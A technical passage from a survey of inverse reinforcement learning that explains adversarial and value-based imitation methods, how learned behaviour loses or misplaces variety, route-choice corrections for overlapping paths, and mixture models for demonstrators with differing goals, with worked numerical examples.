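A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce convincing samples and a discriminator to tell them from real data. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a GAN of a particular kind. Its discriminator gives the probability that a trajectory came from the data as

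$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)},$$

and training it is equivalent to fitting the reward. The link is elegant, but judging whole trajectories worked poorly in practice, according to Gleave and Toyer. The methods that caught on judge one state and action at a time.

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), solves

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

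where $H(\pi)$ is causal entropy and $\lambda$ its weight. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, earning more when the discriminator mistakes its actions for the demonstrator's. As *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) sets out, this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits, minus weighted entropy. That divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds $\ln 2$.

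In GAIL the entropy term is a separate bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, that makes the policy more varied than the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator faces a single choice and picks one option 90 per cent of the time. With a perfect discriminator, the policy learns a 90/10 split when $\lambda = 0$, 86/14 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and 65/35 when $\lambda = 1$.

GAIL leaves no usable reward. When policy and demonstrator match, the best discriminator answers one half everywhere. Osa and colleagues therefore decline to classify it fully as IRL. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, changes the discriminator to get a reward back:

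$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \ln\pi(a\mid s)$. The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is an entropy bonus with a weight of one.

In the 90/10 example, the best $f$ is $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ for the common option and $\ln 0.1 = -2.303$ for the rare one. A policy that chose evenly would receive 0.588 for the common option and −1.609 for the rare one, so it would shift towards the common one. At 90/10, both options yield zero and the policy stops shifting. AIRL's bonus doesn't distort the match as GAIL's does, because $f$ adjusts to offset it.

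At the solution, the function $f$ equals the soft action value minus the soft value of the state. It therefore mixes the reward of an action with what follows from it, and is not yet the demonstrator's reward. AIRL can split $f$ into a reward and a potential-shaping term to try to produce a reward that remains valid when the dynamics change. Gleave and Toyer add that the link between AIRL's training objective and maximum entropy IRL holds in undiscounted, deterministic environments, and only while $f$ is a soft action value minus a soft state value. Training does not guarantee that $f$ keeps this form, and people routinely use AIRL with discounting.

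### Learning soft action values directly

Adversarial training needs two networks that improve against each other, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses one network for the soft action value $Q(s,a)$. The soft value equations then give the soft value $V(s)$ and the policy, and solving them for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

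The entropy term sits inside $V$, in the log-sum-exp, so no separate policy has to chase a moving reward.

It is easy to expect too much from this substitution. Put the implied reward into the likelihood objective for one recorded trip, using the recorded next states and a value of zero at the end. All the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

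The right-hand side is the discounted log-likelihood of the recorded actions. If $Q$ can be any function, maximising it is behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's choices state by state and ignores where they lead. IQ-Learn avoids this by penalising large implied rewards. The penalty ties the value of a state to the values of the states that follow, which accounts for most of the difference between IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning.

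Recordings also contain little information about actions the demonstrator avoided. Rawat and Rust report a result by Kang and colleagues (2025) that GAIL and IQ-Learn control errors only where the demonstrator went, and leave $Q$ undetermined elsewhere. Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, trains one network for $Q$ and another for the expected next value, and penalises violations of the soft value equations. To determine $Q$ fully, it relies on an anchor action in every state, as economists' models often do. If the networks can represent the true functions, GLADIUS provably converges to the best solution. Rawat and Rust call this the first such guarantee for this type of method.

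Other work from 2025 and 2026 combines older and newer methods. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate long-run totals from recorded transitions but can keep the reward linear, so its weights can still be interpreted. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* includes a kernel version that allows a much richer reward and fits it through soft value equations. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates reward and policy updates and estimates feature expectations from samples, much as guided cost learning did ten years earlier. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 application of AIRL to readers of serialised fiction, with the chapter text as the state. Readers can always stop, so fixing the reward for stopping at zero provides the anchor.

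### How variety disappears

All these objectives contain entropy, but the resulting policy can still leave out an entire behaviour. Suppose people walk past a pillar 60 centimetres wide, half of them to the left and half to the right. Their paths cluster one metre either side of its centre, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. We want to model these paths with a single bell curve, which can't have two peaks.

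The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has two directions. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$ averages over what the demonstrators do, so it is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something they did. $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data})$ averages over what the model does, so it is large if the model produces behaviour that no demonstrator shows, but it increases much less if the model omits something they did.

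| Model | KL(data ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ data) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve over both sides | 0.94 | 3.71 | 0.26 |
| Narrow curve on the left | 24.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Maximum likelihood minimises the first column, so it selects the wide curve, under which the walker hits the pillar 23 per cent of the time. Minimising the second column gives a model that always passes safely on the same side. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also lower for this one-sided model than for the wide curve. The choice of divergence would not matter with a more flexible model, such as a policy that first picked a side at random, because it could bring all three columns to zero.

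Sampling methods use both directions at once. The reward is fitted by likelihood, so it has to make both sides attractive. But the sampler's objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)] + H(q) = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_R),$$

where $p_R$ is the distribution that the reward implies. The policy therefore works with the lenient direction. The reward may describe two ways round the pillar while the policy knows only one. In guided cost learning this is built in, since its sampler produces a bell curve over trajectories.

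The entropy bonus only weakly discourages dropping modes. Dropping one of two equally good modes lowers the entropy by exactly $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however different the modes are. A robot that makes 100 moves can recover that entropy by raising the standard deviation of each move by 0.7 per cent. High entropy can therefore come from slightly more jitter on every step of a single route.

Adversarial training can also leave the policy stuck in one mode. If the policy always goes left, the best discriminator gives left a probability of one third of being real, and right a probability of one. Going right would therefore earn more reward, so in principle the policy should shift towards it. But the policy learns only from its own attempts, and if it never goes right, it never receives that reward. The risk is greatest when every path between the two modes is bad, as when a pillar is in the way.

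Finn, Christiano and colleagues count this trade as a benefit. They argue that a limited model trained by likelihood alone assigns much of its probability to behaviour nobody would show, while adversarial training produces less diverse but more realistic samples. They are surely right for a robot that must put a plate in a rack, but a realistic model that misses half the behaviour is bad for forecasting which side of the pillar to keep clear.

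They argue from the objectives rather than counting lost modes, and the usual scores wouldn't provide that count. A robot that knows only one of two good ways to place a plate still succeeds every time. Under the value-based score that Wulfmeier and colleagues used, a policy that takes only one of two equally rewarding routes still gets the maximum score. Rusu and colleagues measured the average distance between real walks and ten simulated ones. At the pillar, ignoring the small spread, that distance is one metre whether the policy splits evenly, always goes left or walks straight into the pillar. Detecting a lost mode requires defining the modes, running the policy a few hundred times from the same start and counting how often it follows each one.

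### Choosing a method and watching it train

Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL all run the policy during training, so they need a simulator or a machine that can fail safely. With recordings alone, the realistic options are behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn and methods like GLADIUS. Cloning should always be the baseline. Its small mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones, so a more elaborate method that can't beat it on long runs has learned nothing useful about the consequences of actions. Rawat and Rust warn that methods without an explicit model of the dynamics still assume that demonstrators correctly anticipated what their actions would do, and that predicting behaviour under changed dynamics requires a model.

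In GAIL, the entropy weight adds randomness to the policy directly, so the user should choose it by checking predictions on held-out demonstrations. In AIRL and guided cost learning, it sets the scale of the reward, so reusing the reward requires keeping the same weight. For example, a reward that produces a 90/10 policy at a weight of one produces a 75/25 policy at a weight of two.

**Reward architecture.** The gallery result suggests starting with a linear reward on sensible features, which keeps the problem convex, preserves the feature-matching guarantee, and gives weights that can be interpreted. A neural network is worth using only if it clearly improves the likelihood of held-out demonstrations.

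Several signs during training point to trouble:

- A few samples carry most of the importance weight. If one trajectory in a hundred holds 90 per cent of it, the estimate is worth little more than a single sample. The effective number is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, here about 1.2.
- The estimated likelihood keeps climbing while the policy stops changing. The reward is probably rising on demonstrations that the sampler doesn't reach.
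- The discriminator's accuracy settles well above one half. For the walker who always goes left, the best possible discriminator is right 75 per cent of the time. The demonstrations that it still recognises with near certainty are the ones to look at, because they come from the missing mode.
- The discriminator's accuracy falls to one half almost at once. The policy is unlikely to be that good so early, and a discriminator that is too weak gives the same reading.
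- A constant reward does as well as the learned one, which suggests termination bias.
- Different random starts give policies that prefer different sides. Each run may look confident and score well, and only the comparison shows that every one of them has dropped something.

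## What decides how varied the inferred behaviour is

How much variety a maximum entropy IRL model shows, and where, depends on the features, the scale of the reward and the number of similar paths on the map. The method by itself gives only a weak guarantee of variety, though papers often present variety as something it supplies automatically. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes a model that favours high reward "while retaining behavioral diversity".

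### What the model guarantees

With finite reward weights, the model gives every feasible path some probability. Gleave and Toyer note that it can therefore account for any set of demonstrations. In a deterministic world, paths with equal reward also have equal probability. Both properties hold for the distribution implied by the reward, but a neural-network policy trained on that reward can still miss one of its modes.

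Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives some probability to every feasible path, including paths that nobody would take. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) uses an example network with four routes, of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6. At a reward of −1 per unit of length, the routes have probabilities of 66, 24, 9 and 1 per cent. Adding one road that leads back to the start makes the number of routes infinite. In the model, about 3 per cent of trips then include at least one lap, and about one in a thousand includes two or more.

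These absurd paths seem to do little harm to the fit. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network with 15 paths, where the true weight on travel time was −2. A fit that included all 15 paths estimated −2.15. A fit that included only five, plus whichever path the traveller had taken, failed to converge and ended at +3.35, which would mean that travellers preferred longer trips. When the simulated travellers themselves ignored the three worst paths, the fit with all 15 still gave −2.04. The network is tiny, but the result makes sense because a very bad path has too little probability to change the averages much, whereas leaving out a popular one distorts the weights to compensate for its absence.

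The model infers the most varied behaviour that matches the demonstrators' feature averages, so its variety may differ from theirs. In a deterministic world, the recorded behaviour is itself one of the candidates that match these averages, so an exact fit never has lower entropy than the data and usually has more. If the demonstrators have preferences that the features don't capture, the model omits them and infers more varied behaviour.

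### Features decide where the variety goes

Suppose cars approach an obstacle at position 0 on a road. In the data, 48 per cent pass it at position −1, 48 per cent pass at +1, and 4 per cent hit it. The average position is zero. If position is the only feature, the most spread-out distribution with that average gives each of the three positions a probability of one third.

| | −1 | 0 (obstacle) | +1 | Entropy (nats) |
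|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 48% | 4% | 48% | 0.83 |
| Model matching mean position | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 |
| Model also matching mean squared position | 48% | 4% | 48% | 0.83 |

A third of the model's cars hit the obstacle, eight times as many as in the data, and recording more cars would not change this. The model's behaviour is more varied than the drivers', but only because more of its cars hit the obstacle. If the sample is lopsided, with 60 per cent of cars passing at −1 and 36 per cent at +1, the fit shifts towards −1 but still sends 32 per cent into the obstacle. With position as the only feature, each step to the right multiplies the probability by the same factor, so no weight can produce two peaks with a gap between them.

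Squared position is 1 on either side and 0 at the obstacle, and it averages 0.96 in the data. With a weight of $w$ on it, and none on position itself, the model matches that average when

$$\frac{2e^{w}}{1+2e^{w}} = 0.96, \quad\text{so}\quad e^{w} = 12 \quad\text{and}\quad w = \ln 12 \approx 2.48.$$

The fit now reproduces the data exactly, and its reward makes passing on either side 2.48 units better than hitting the obstacle.

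Squared position works as a feature here because cars have only three positions to choose from. If they could pass at any distance on open ground, matching the mean and the mean square of position would give a bell curve centred on the obstacle. On a road with kerbs at −1.5 and +1.5, the same matching would crowd cars against the kerbs, because the reward keeps rising with distance from the obstacle. A feature that records whether a car hits the obstacle avoids both problems, but would spread cars evenly over the rest of the road.

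The match in the last row is exact because the two averages, together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, determine all three probabilities, leaving nothing for entropy to decide. Similarly, in a larger world where the features identify every state and action, matching the averages fixes the frequency of each action wherever the demonstrators went, so the model copies the data, as in Ho and Ermon's result. In a state that no demonstrator visited, there is no frequency to copy, so the policy depends on the penalty on the weights or on how a neural network extrapolates.

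Even with such detailed features, maximising entropy still determines how successive choices relate to each other. Suppose cars pass two obstacles and return to the centre of the road in between. Half of the cars pass both obstacles on the left, and the other half pass both on the right. The features record only the even split at each obstacle, so the fitted model chooses a side independently each time. Half of its cars therefore switch sides, although no real car did. Adding the earlier side to the state removes this error. Data that mix several drivers with fixed habits produce the same pattern.

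The choice of features determines which differences between behaviours the model can ignore. With few features, the model spreads probability evenly over behaviours that may differ in important ways, but with very many it copies the data. A useful check is to compare the fitted model with the data on something that was not a feature, such as the share of cars that hit the obstacle.

### Reward scale and temperature are one quantity

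When one action has a soft value $\Delta$ higher than the only alternative and the temperature is $\alpha$, the model takes the better action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\alpha}}.$$

When the temperature $\alpha$ is 1, a gap $\Delta$ of 1 between the values of two actions gives a 73/27 split, and a gap of 2 gives 88/12. Halving the temperature with the gap still at 1 also gives 88/12. Only the ratio $\Delta/\alpha$ affects behaviour, so choices alone can't distinguish a demonstrator who cares twice as much from one who is half as random. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability of the best action approaches 1. As the temperature rises without limit, all actions become equally likely.

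Suppose one commuter's fitted weights are −0.8 per minute and −2.4 per turn, and another's are −1.6 and −4.8. Both would accept up to three extra minutes to avoid a turn, and we can compare them this way because the scale of the weights cancels in the ratio. The second commuter chooses more consistently, but we can't conclude that they care more about their time.

Raising the temperature after fitting, to get more diverse behaviour from a simulation, moves probability from better actions to worse ones, and the averages no longer match the data. In the obstacle example, doubling the temperature raises collisions from 4 to 13 per cent and adds no variety between left and right, which were already equally likely.

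A single scale also applies to trips of every length. At −0.834 per minute, a driver chooses a 3-minute route over a 4-minute one 70 per cent of the time, and a 60-minute route over a 61-minute one just as often. Real drivers may barely notice one minute in an hour. *Path Size Logit route choice models* (Duncan, Watling and colleagues, 2020) includes in its survey a model called the "weibit" that addresses this problem. In its usual form, the odds here would depend on the ratio of the two travel times. If we set it to give the same 70/30 split on the short trip, it gives 51/49 on the long one.

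### Spread in the model is not randomness in the person

People's choices can look random to an analyst even if they aren't. In the economists' account, people always take the best option but earn hidden rewards that the analyst can't see. John Rust developed a version for sequences of choices in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces engines. Rawat and Rust show that if the hidden rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (roughly a bell curve with a longer upper tail) with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, the choices the analyst sees follow exactly the soft-optimal policy with temperature $\sigma$. The soft value equations also hold, because the expected value of the best option, including its hidden reward, is $\sigma\ln\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}$.

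The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the hidden rewards. When someone picks an action that has probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, its hidden reward averages $-\sigma\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, because people tend to choose an unlikely action only when something unseen strongly favours it. Averaged over all actions, weighted by their probabilities, this is $\sigma$ times the entropy. With $\sigma = 1$, a driver choosing between two equally fast roads gains 0.69 units on average by taking whichever is better that day. In the maximum entropy account, the driver receives the same 0.69 units for choosing at random.

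Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention another interpretation, by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but that theory covers a single choice and does not extend easily to sequences. We can't tell from a good fit whether the variety comes from a preference for entropy, the effort of learning about the options, or random mistakes.

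Whether a new road benefits anyone can depend on why drivers' choices vary. Suppose a town with one road to work builds a second, identical one. Route-choice research uses the soft value at the origin to measure accessibility, and here it rises by $\ln 2$. For a driver with a weight of −0.834 per minute, that is equivalent to saving about 50 seconds a trip. This benefit may be real if hidden reasons cause the variety, because on some days the new road will suit the driver better, but a driver whose varied choices are mistakes gains nothing from choosing at random between identical roads.

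More data can sometimes narrow down the cause. Suppose cars come towards the obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and every driver who avoids the obstacle passes it on the side away from the traffic. Adding the position of the traffic to the state then cuts the entropy of the choice from 0.83 to 0.17 nats, because the traffic explains most of the apparent randomness. Repeated trips by the same driver also help. If each choice is independent, two trips past the obstacle end in the same position 46 per cent of the time, whereas drivers with fixed habits repeat themselves every time. Repeated trips still can't distinguish a random choice from an unrecorded reason that changes daily.

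### Counting paths

The number of paths also affects variety. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. A model that bases each action's probability on its best future value gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third, because having two routes continue from the shared road raises that road's soft value by $\ln 2$ and makes it twice as likely as the separate road.

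Ziebart and colleagues call the local model's fault label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences. One consequence is that the best route may not be the most likely. If each of the two overlapping routes is half a unit better than the separate one, the local model gives them 31 per cent each and the worse route 38 per cent, while the maximum entropy model gives 38, 38 and 23 per cent. The local model's probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. If the three routes are equally good and reach the destination by different roads, a driver returning home faces all three at the first junction, and the local model gives each a third. Bayesian IRL in its original form has the same bias. The local model also predicted unseen trips in Pittsburgh less well than the maximum entropy model did.

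Transport researchers have long objected that the equal split treats two nearly identical routes as separate options (for example, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015, *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*). Neither the local model nor the path model measures overlap. The local model gives 50/25/25 whether the two routes separate after the first metre or before the last, and the path model gives a third each in both cases. The path model's equal split is right for routes that really differ, and the local model's split is right for near-duplicates only by accident.

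Near-duplicate routes can have a large effect on the inferred probabilities. Suppose a city has one motorway route and ten street routes that differ only by a block here and there, and all eleven have equal reward. The motorway gets a probability of 1/11, or 9 per cent. This is unrealistic because, in the hidden-reward account, the formula treats each street route's hidden reward as an independent draw, and the best of ten draws is usually high. But if the streets are pleasant today, they are pleasant on all ten routes, so the draws should be nearly identical.

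The error also affects the learned reward. If drivers split evenly between the motorway and the streets, a model with a feature for motorway use needs a weight of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on it to match the data. At −0.834 per minute, that weight suggests drivers would drive almost three minutes longer to use the motorway, although they are indifferent. If someone then redraws the map in more detail, with a hundred street routes, the same reward predicts a motorway share of 9 per cent, even though the roads and the drivers haven't changed.

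In continuous spaces, near-duplicates always exist. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out in *LESS is More* that a robot arm's possible movements form a continuum, and that some have many similar neighbours while others, such as those that squeeze between two obstacles, have few. Suppose a robot can pass through a gap one metre wide or one four metres wide, with equal reward everywhere. If it spends three time steps in the gap and can choose its sideways position freely at each, the wide gap has $4^3 = 64$ times as many paths, so the maximum entropy model gives the narrow gap 1.5 per cent of the probability. Halving the time step means six steps in the gap, and the narrow gap's share falls to 0.02 per cent. The predicted variety therefore depends on the time step the programmer chooses.

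### Corrections from route-choice economics

Transport economists worked on this problem before maximum entropy IRL existed. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) introduced the field's main model, recursive logit, in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*. In this model, travellers choose one road segment at a time, which the paper shows is equivalent to a logit model (the exponential formula) over infinitely many paths. Zimmermann and Frejinger state that Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 maximum entropy IRL model is equivalent to recursive logit, apart from how the two compute the soft values. Corrections for one therefore apply to the other.

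The most widely used correction is path-size logit, which Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire described in 1999. It multiplies each route's exponential by a term for how distinct the route is:

$$P(j) \propto \kappa_j^{\,\beta}\, e^{v_j}, \qquad \kappa_j = \sum_{a\in j} \frac{\ell_a}{L_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N_a}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the route's reward, $\ell_a$ is the length of segment $a$, $L_j$ is the length of the whole route, and $N_a$ is the number of routes that use the segment. A route that shares no segments with other routes has $\kappa_j = 1$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\beta = 0$ turns it off.

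Nested logit groups similar routes and gives each group its own scale $\mu$, between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to assuming that the hidden rewards of routes in a group are correlated. If the ten street routes form one group, the motorway's share is $1/(1+10^{\mu})$.

| Correction | Motorway's share |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Path size, street routes share 90% of their length | 34% |
| Path size, street routes share 99% of their length | 48% |
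| Nested, $\mu = 0.5$ | 24% |
| Nested, $\mu = 0.1$ | 44% |

In the path-size rows, $\beta = 1$ and all ten street routes share the same stretch. As the routes become identical, both methods approach an even split.

Path size is simple but depends heavily on which routes are on the list. Suppose someone adds a route that follows the first 90 per cent of the motorway and then detours for hours. Hardly anyone would take it, but the motorway's $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.55, and its share falls from 34 to 22 per cent. Duncan and colleagues identify this as the key problem with path-size logit. In their adaptive version, routes count towards each other's path size in proportion to their relative choice probabilities, so a route that nobody takes has almost no influence. The probabilities then appear on both sides of the equation, so a program has to solve for them by iteration.

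Leaving routes out also causes problems. In its comparison of models, *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) gives path-size logit the five shortest paths for each pair of endpoints. If all ten street routes were slightly shorter than the motorway, such a list would omit the motorway. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) describes the need to generate a list of routes, and the sensitivity of the estimates to that list, as persistent challenges for path-based models.

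Fosgerau and colleagues avoid the list with an attribute called link size, which makes a similar correction segment by segment, so the backward pass can include it like any other feature. Link size depends on the traffic expected on each segment. However, *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) points out that computing that traffic requires setting the reward weights in advance and repeating the calculation for every pair of endpoints. A road closure also makes any correction computed beforehand out of date.

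Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) instead build the nesting into the network by giving each road segment its own scale. Mai, Chan and Jaillet's 2019 generalisation of maximum causal entropy, which gives each state its own entropy weight, works in much the same way. The 2015 paper shows the effect on a network with two groups of three routes. Closing the most popular route raises the probabilities of the other two routes in its group by 151 per cent and those of the three routes in the other group by 93 per cent. The plain model would raise all five by the same percentage, even if the closed route had a near-duplicate that should attract most of its traffic.

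The price is computation. In the plain model with deterministic moves and no discounting, the exponentials of the soft values satisfy a system of linear equations,

$$e^{V(s)} = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)}\,e^{V(s')},$$

where $s'$ is the segment that action $a$ leads to. A computer can solve this system directly, even when the network contains loops. With different scales, the equations are no longer linear. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that fitting a model of cyclists' routes on a network of 42,384 segments took one hour with recursive logit and 336 hours, or two weeks, with the nested version.

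Some alternatives require less computation. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) subtracts a penalty at each junction that depends on the number of roads leaving it. At full strength, the penalty is the logarithm of that number, and the three-route example returns to the 50/25/25 split that Ziebart and colleagues criticised. The penalty also applies at junctions whose roads lead to quite different places. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) replaces the exponential formula with one in which routes compete more closely the more they overlap, and it doesn't need a list of paths.

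### A correction from robotics

Robot movements have no road segments to share, so Bobu and colleagues measure similarity directly. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by the density of similar trajectories:

$$p(\tau) \propto \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} s(\tau,\tau')}.$$

The similarity $s(\tau,\tau')$ is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls as their features become more different. If the ten street routes have identical features that differ greatly from the motorway's, each street route has a density of ten, and the motorway's share is one half.

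If the similarity function is very wide, all trajectories count as similar, and if it is very narrow, none do. In both cases the denominator is the same for every trajectory, so the correction disappears. Bobu and colleagues choose the width automatically from a sample of trajectories.

An online experiment tested LESS by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. For this second grid, the exponential formula predicts 23 per cent and LESS predicts 47.5. The result differs from the exponential prediction by a statistically significant amount, but only 37 people saw the second grid, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 25 to 57 per cent. A partial correction for similar paths would fit the data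 as well as the full correction in LESS. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicts.

Similarity also affects what a robot infers from a demonstration. The robot learns too little from a movement with many similar high-reward alternatives, because the exponential formula gives that movement a low probability under every candidate reward, and it learns too much from a movement with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative movements. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results from single demonstrations with samples of 100 movements or fewer, but had no advantage at 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the exponential formula was more consistent. They did not know the true rewards,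 so neither result shows which model was more accurate.

LESS also depends on the choice of features. If the only features are travel time and number of turns, two routes on opposite banks of a river count as duplicates when they match on both, even if every driver regards them as different. Bobu and colleagues suggest comparing whole trajectories when the features are in doubt, which would distinguish the two routes.

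One can check whether any of these corrections is needed by grouping the recorded trips by corridor, such as motorway, streets and river, and comparing each corridor's share with the model's prediction. If the model overpredicts the corridors with many near-identical routes, it is counting as separate the paths that drivers treat as one. The comparison is informative only if the model has no separate feature for each corridor, because a weight on such a feature would compensate for the error and make the shares match.

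## When the variety comes from several goals or from systematic error

A model can reproduce how varied people's choices are without explaining why they vary. Suppose drivers take the river road on half their trips and the motorway on the rest. They may be indifferent between the roads, or they may prefer one but choose carelessly. Some may love the river road while others avoid it. Or they may all want the faster road but misjudge which one that is. Maximum entropy IRL with one reward and one temperature gives the same result in all four cases because the recorded averages are the same. It also can't use the choices to estimate the temperature separately from the scale of the reward.

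Fitting the model also hides evidence of the cause, because it drives the overall residual of every feature (the observed average minus the predicted one) to zero. To find the cause, a user has to break the residuals down by driver, by moment within a trip and by situation.

### Two groups and one average reward

Suppose the two roads take equally long and the only feature is whether a trip follows the river. Half the drivers have a weight of +2 on this feature and the other half have a weight of −2. Together they take the river road half the time, so the fitted weight is zero, which describes an indifferent driver even though none of the drivers is indifferent. If 70 per cent of the drivers had the +2 weight, the fitted weight would be +0.63, which describes a mild liking for the river that none of them has.

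Now suppose the town introduces a toll on the river road that costs every driver 2 units.

| | River trips before the toll | River trips after |
|---|---|---|
| River lovers | 88% | 50% |
| River avoiders | 12% | 2% |
| All drivers | 50% | 26% |
| Pooled model | 50% | 12% |

The pooled model fits perfectly before the toll but predicts less than half of the remaining river traffic afterwards. It also greatly overstates how unpredictable individual drivers are, giving a choice entropy of 0.69 nats when each driver's is actually 0.37.

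If nobody recorded who was driving, these data are identical to those of indifferent drivers, so no method can tell the two populations apart. Two trips per driver are enough to reveal a difference, because indifferent drivers repeat their first choice 50 per cent of the time, while drivers from the two groups repeat it 79 per cent.

### Fitting a mixture of rewards

In 2011 Babes-Vroman and colleagues proposed sorting trajectories into groups and learning a reward for each group at the same time. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved categories. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* gives the equations for maximum entropy IRL. If group $k$ makes up a share $\rho_k$ of the population and has weights $w_k$, a trajectory has probability

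$$p(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\,\frac{e^{w_k\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w_k)}.$$

EM alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability $g_{ik}$ that trajectory $i$ came from group $k$, given the current weights:

$$g_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\,p(\tau_i\mid w_k)}{\sum_j \rho_j\,p(\tau_i\mid w_j)}.$$

The second sets each share $\rho_k$ to the average of $g_{ik}$ over all trajectories, and moves each group's weights along the gradient

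$$\sum_i g_{ik}\big(\phi(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{w_k}[\phi]\big).$$

This is the ordinary fitting loop, run once per group, with each trip counted fractionally. If we know who drove each trip, we multiply the probabilities of all of a driver's trips and assign the driver to a group instead of assigning each trip separately.

Suppose four drivers make five trips each and take the river road 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. The fit starts with two groups of equal share, whose weights on the river road are +0.5 and −0.5. The first driver's trips are $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ times as likely under the first group, so that driver belongs to it with probability 92 per cent. The probabilities for the other three are 82, 18 and 8 per cent. When each driver's trips are weighted by these probabilities, the first group takes the river road on 81 per cent of trips, so its weight rises to 1.43. The next two rounds raise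 it to 2.15 and then 2.19, where it settles. The second group's weight is the negative of the first's.

If both weights start at zero, every driver belongs equally to both groups, and EM stays at the pooled answer. The likelihood of a mixture is not concave, so a user should run EM from several starting points and keep the best result.

Here the mixture adds two parameters and raises the total log-likelihood from −13.9 to −9.3. Under Akaike's criterion, a rough rule, the gain should be at least one nat per extra parameter, so a gain of 4.6 nats easily justifies the second group.

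Real differences in taste don't always improve the fit much. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* pooled ten simulated walks by an agent that liked grass with ten by an agent that liked rocks. The method recovered the opposite tastes, but over 50 such data sets, adding a second group improved the log-likelihood by an average of only 0.033 nats per walk. That is about 0.7 nats for all 20 walks, and it required a second set of terrain weights. The paper reports the improvement as statistically significant, which is possible with 50 data sets, but someone with only one data set would have had little reason to add the second group.

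Researchers have also used EM to sort students by how they learn. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes one such study and notes that its method could handle only discrete states, built from 17 features. The paper also lists Bayesian versions that infer the number of groups, including one that Arora and colleagues built on maximum entropy IRL in 2021.

One reward with better features may explain the variety, so it is worth checking this before splitting the data. A fraudster who only sometimes switches cards may have a single goal and be reacting to events. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a feature for switching cards while keeping the same device after the payment system has rejected a payment as risky. With features like this, one linear reward can favour switching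 in some circumstances and not in others, provided the data include a record of those circumstances.

### Hidden codes in neural-network policies

For neural-network policies, the best-known equivalent of a mixture is *InfoGAIL* (2017). It extends GAIL, which assumes a single expert and has no incentive to separate the different behaviours in its data. InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input $c$, a code, so that it becomes $\pi(a\mid s,c)$. It also rewards the policy for high mutual information between the code and the trajectory, which measures how much we learn about the code by watching what the policy does:

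$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c\mid\tau).$$

Nobody can compute this directly, so a second network guesses the code from the behaviour, and its success gives a lower bound.

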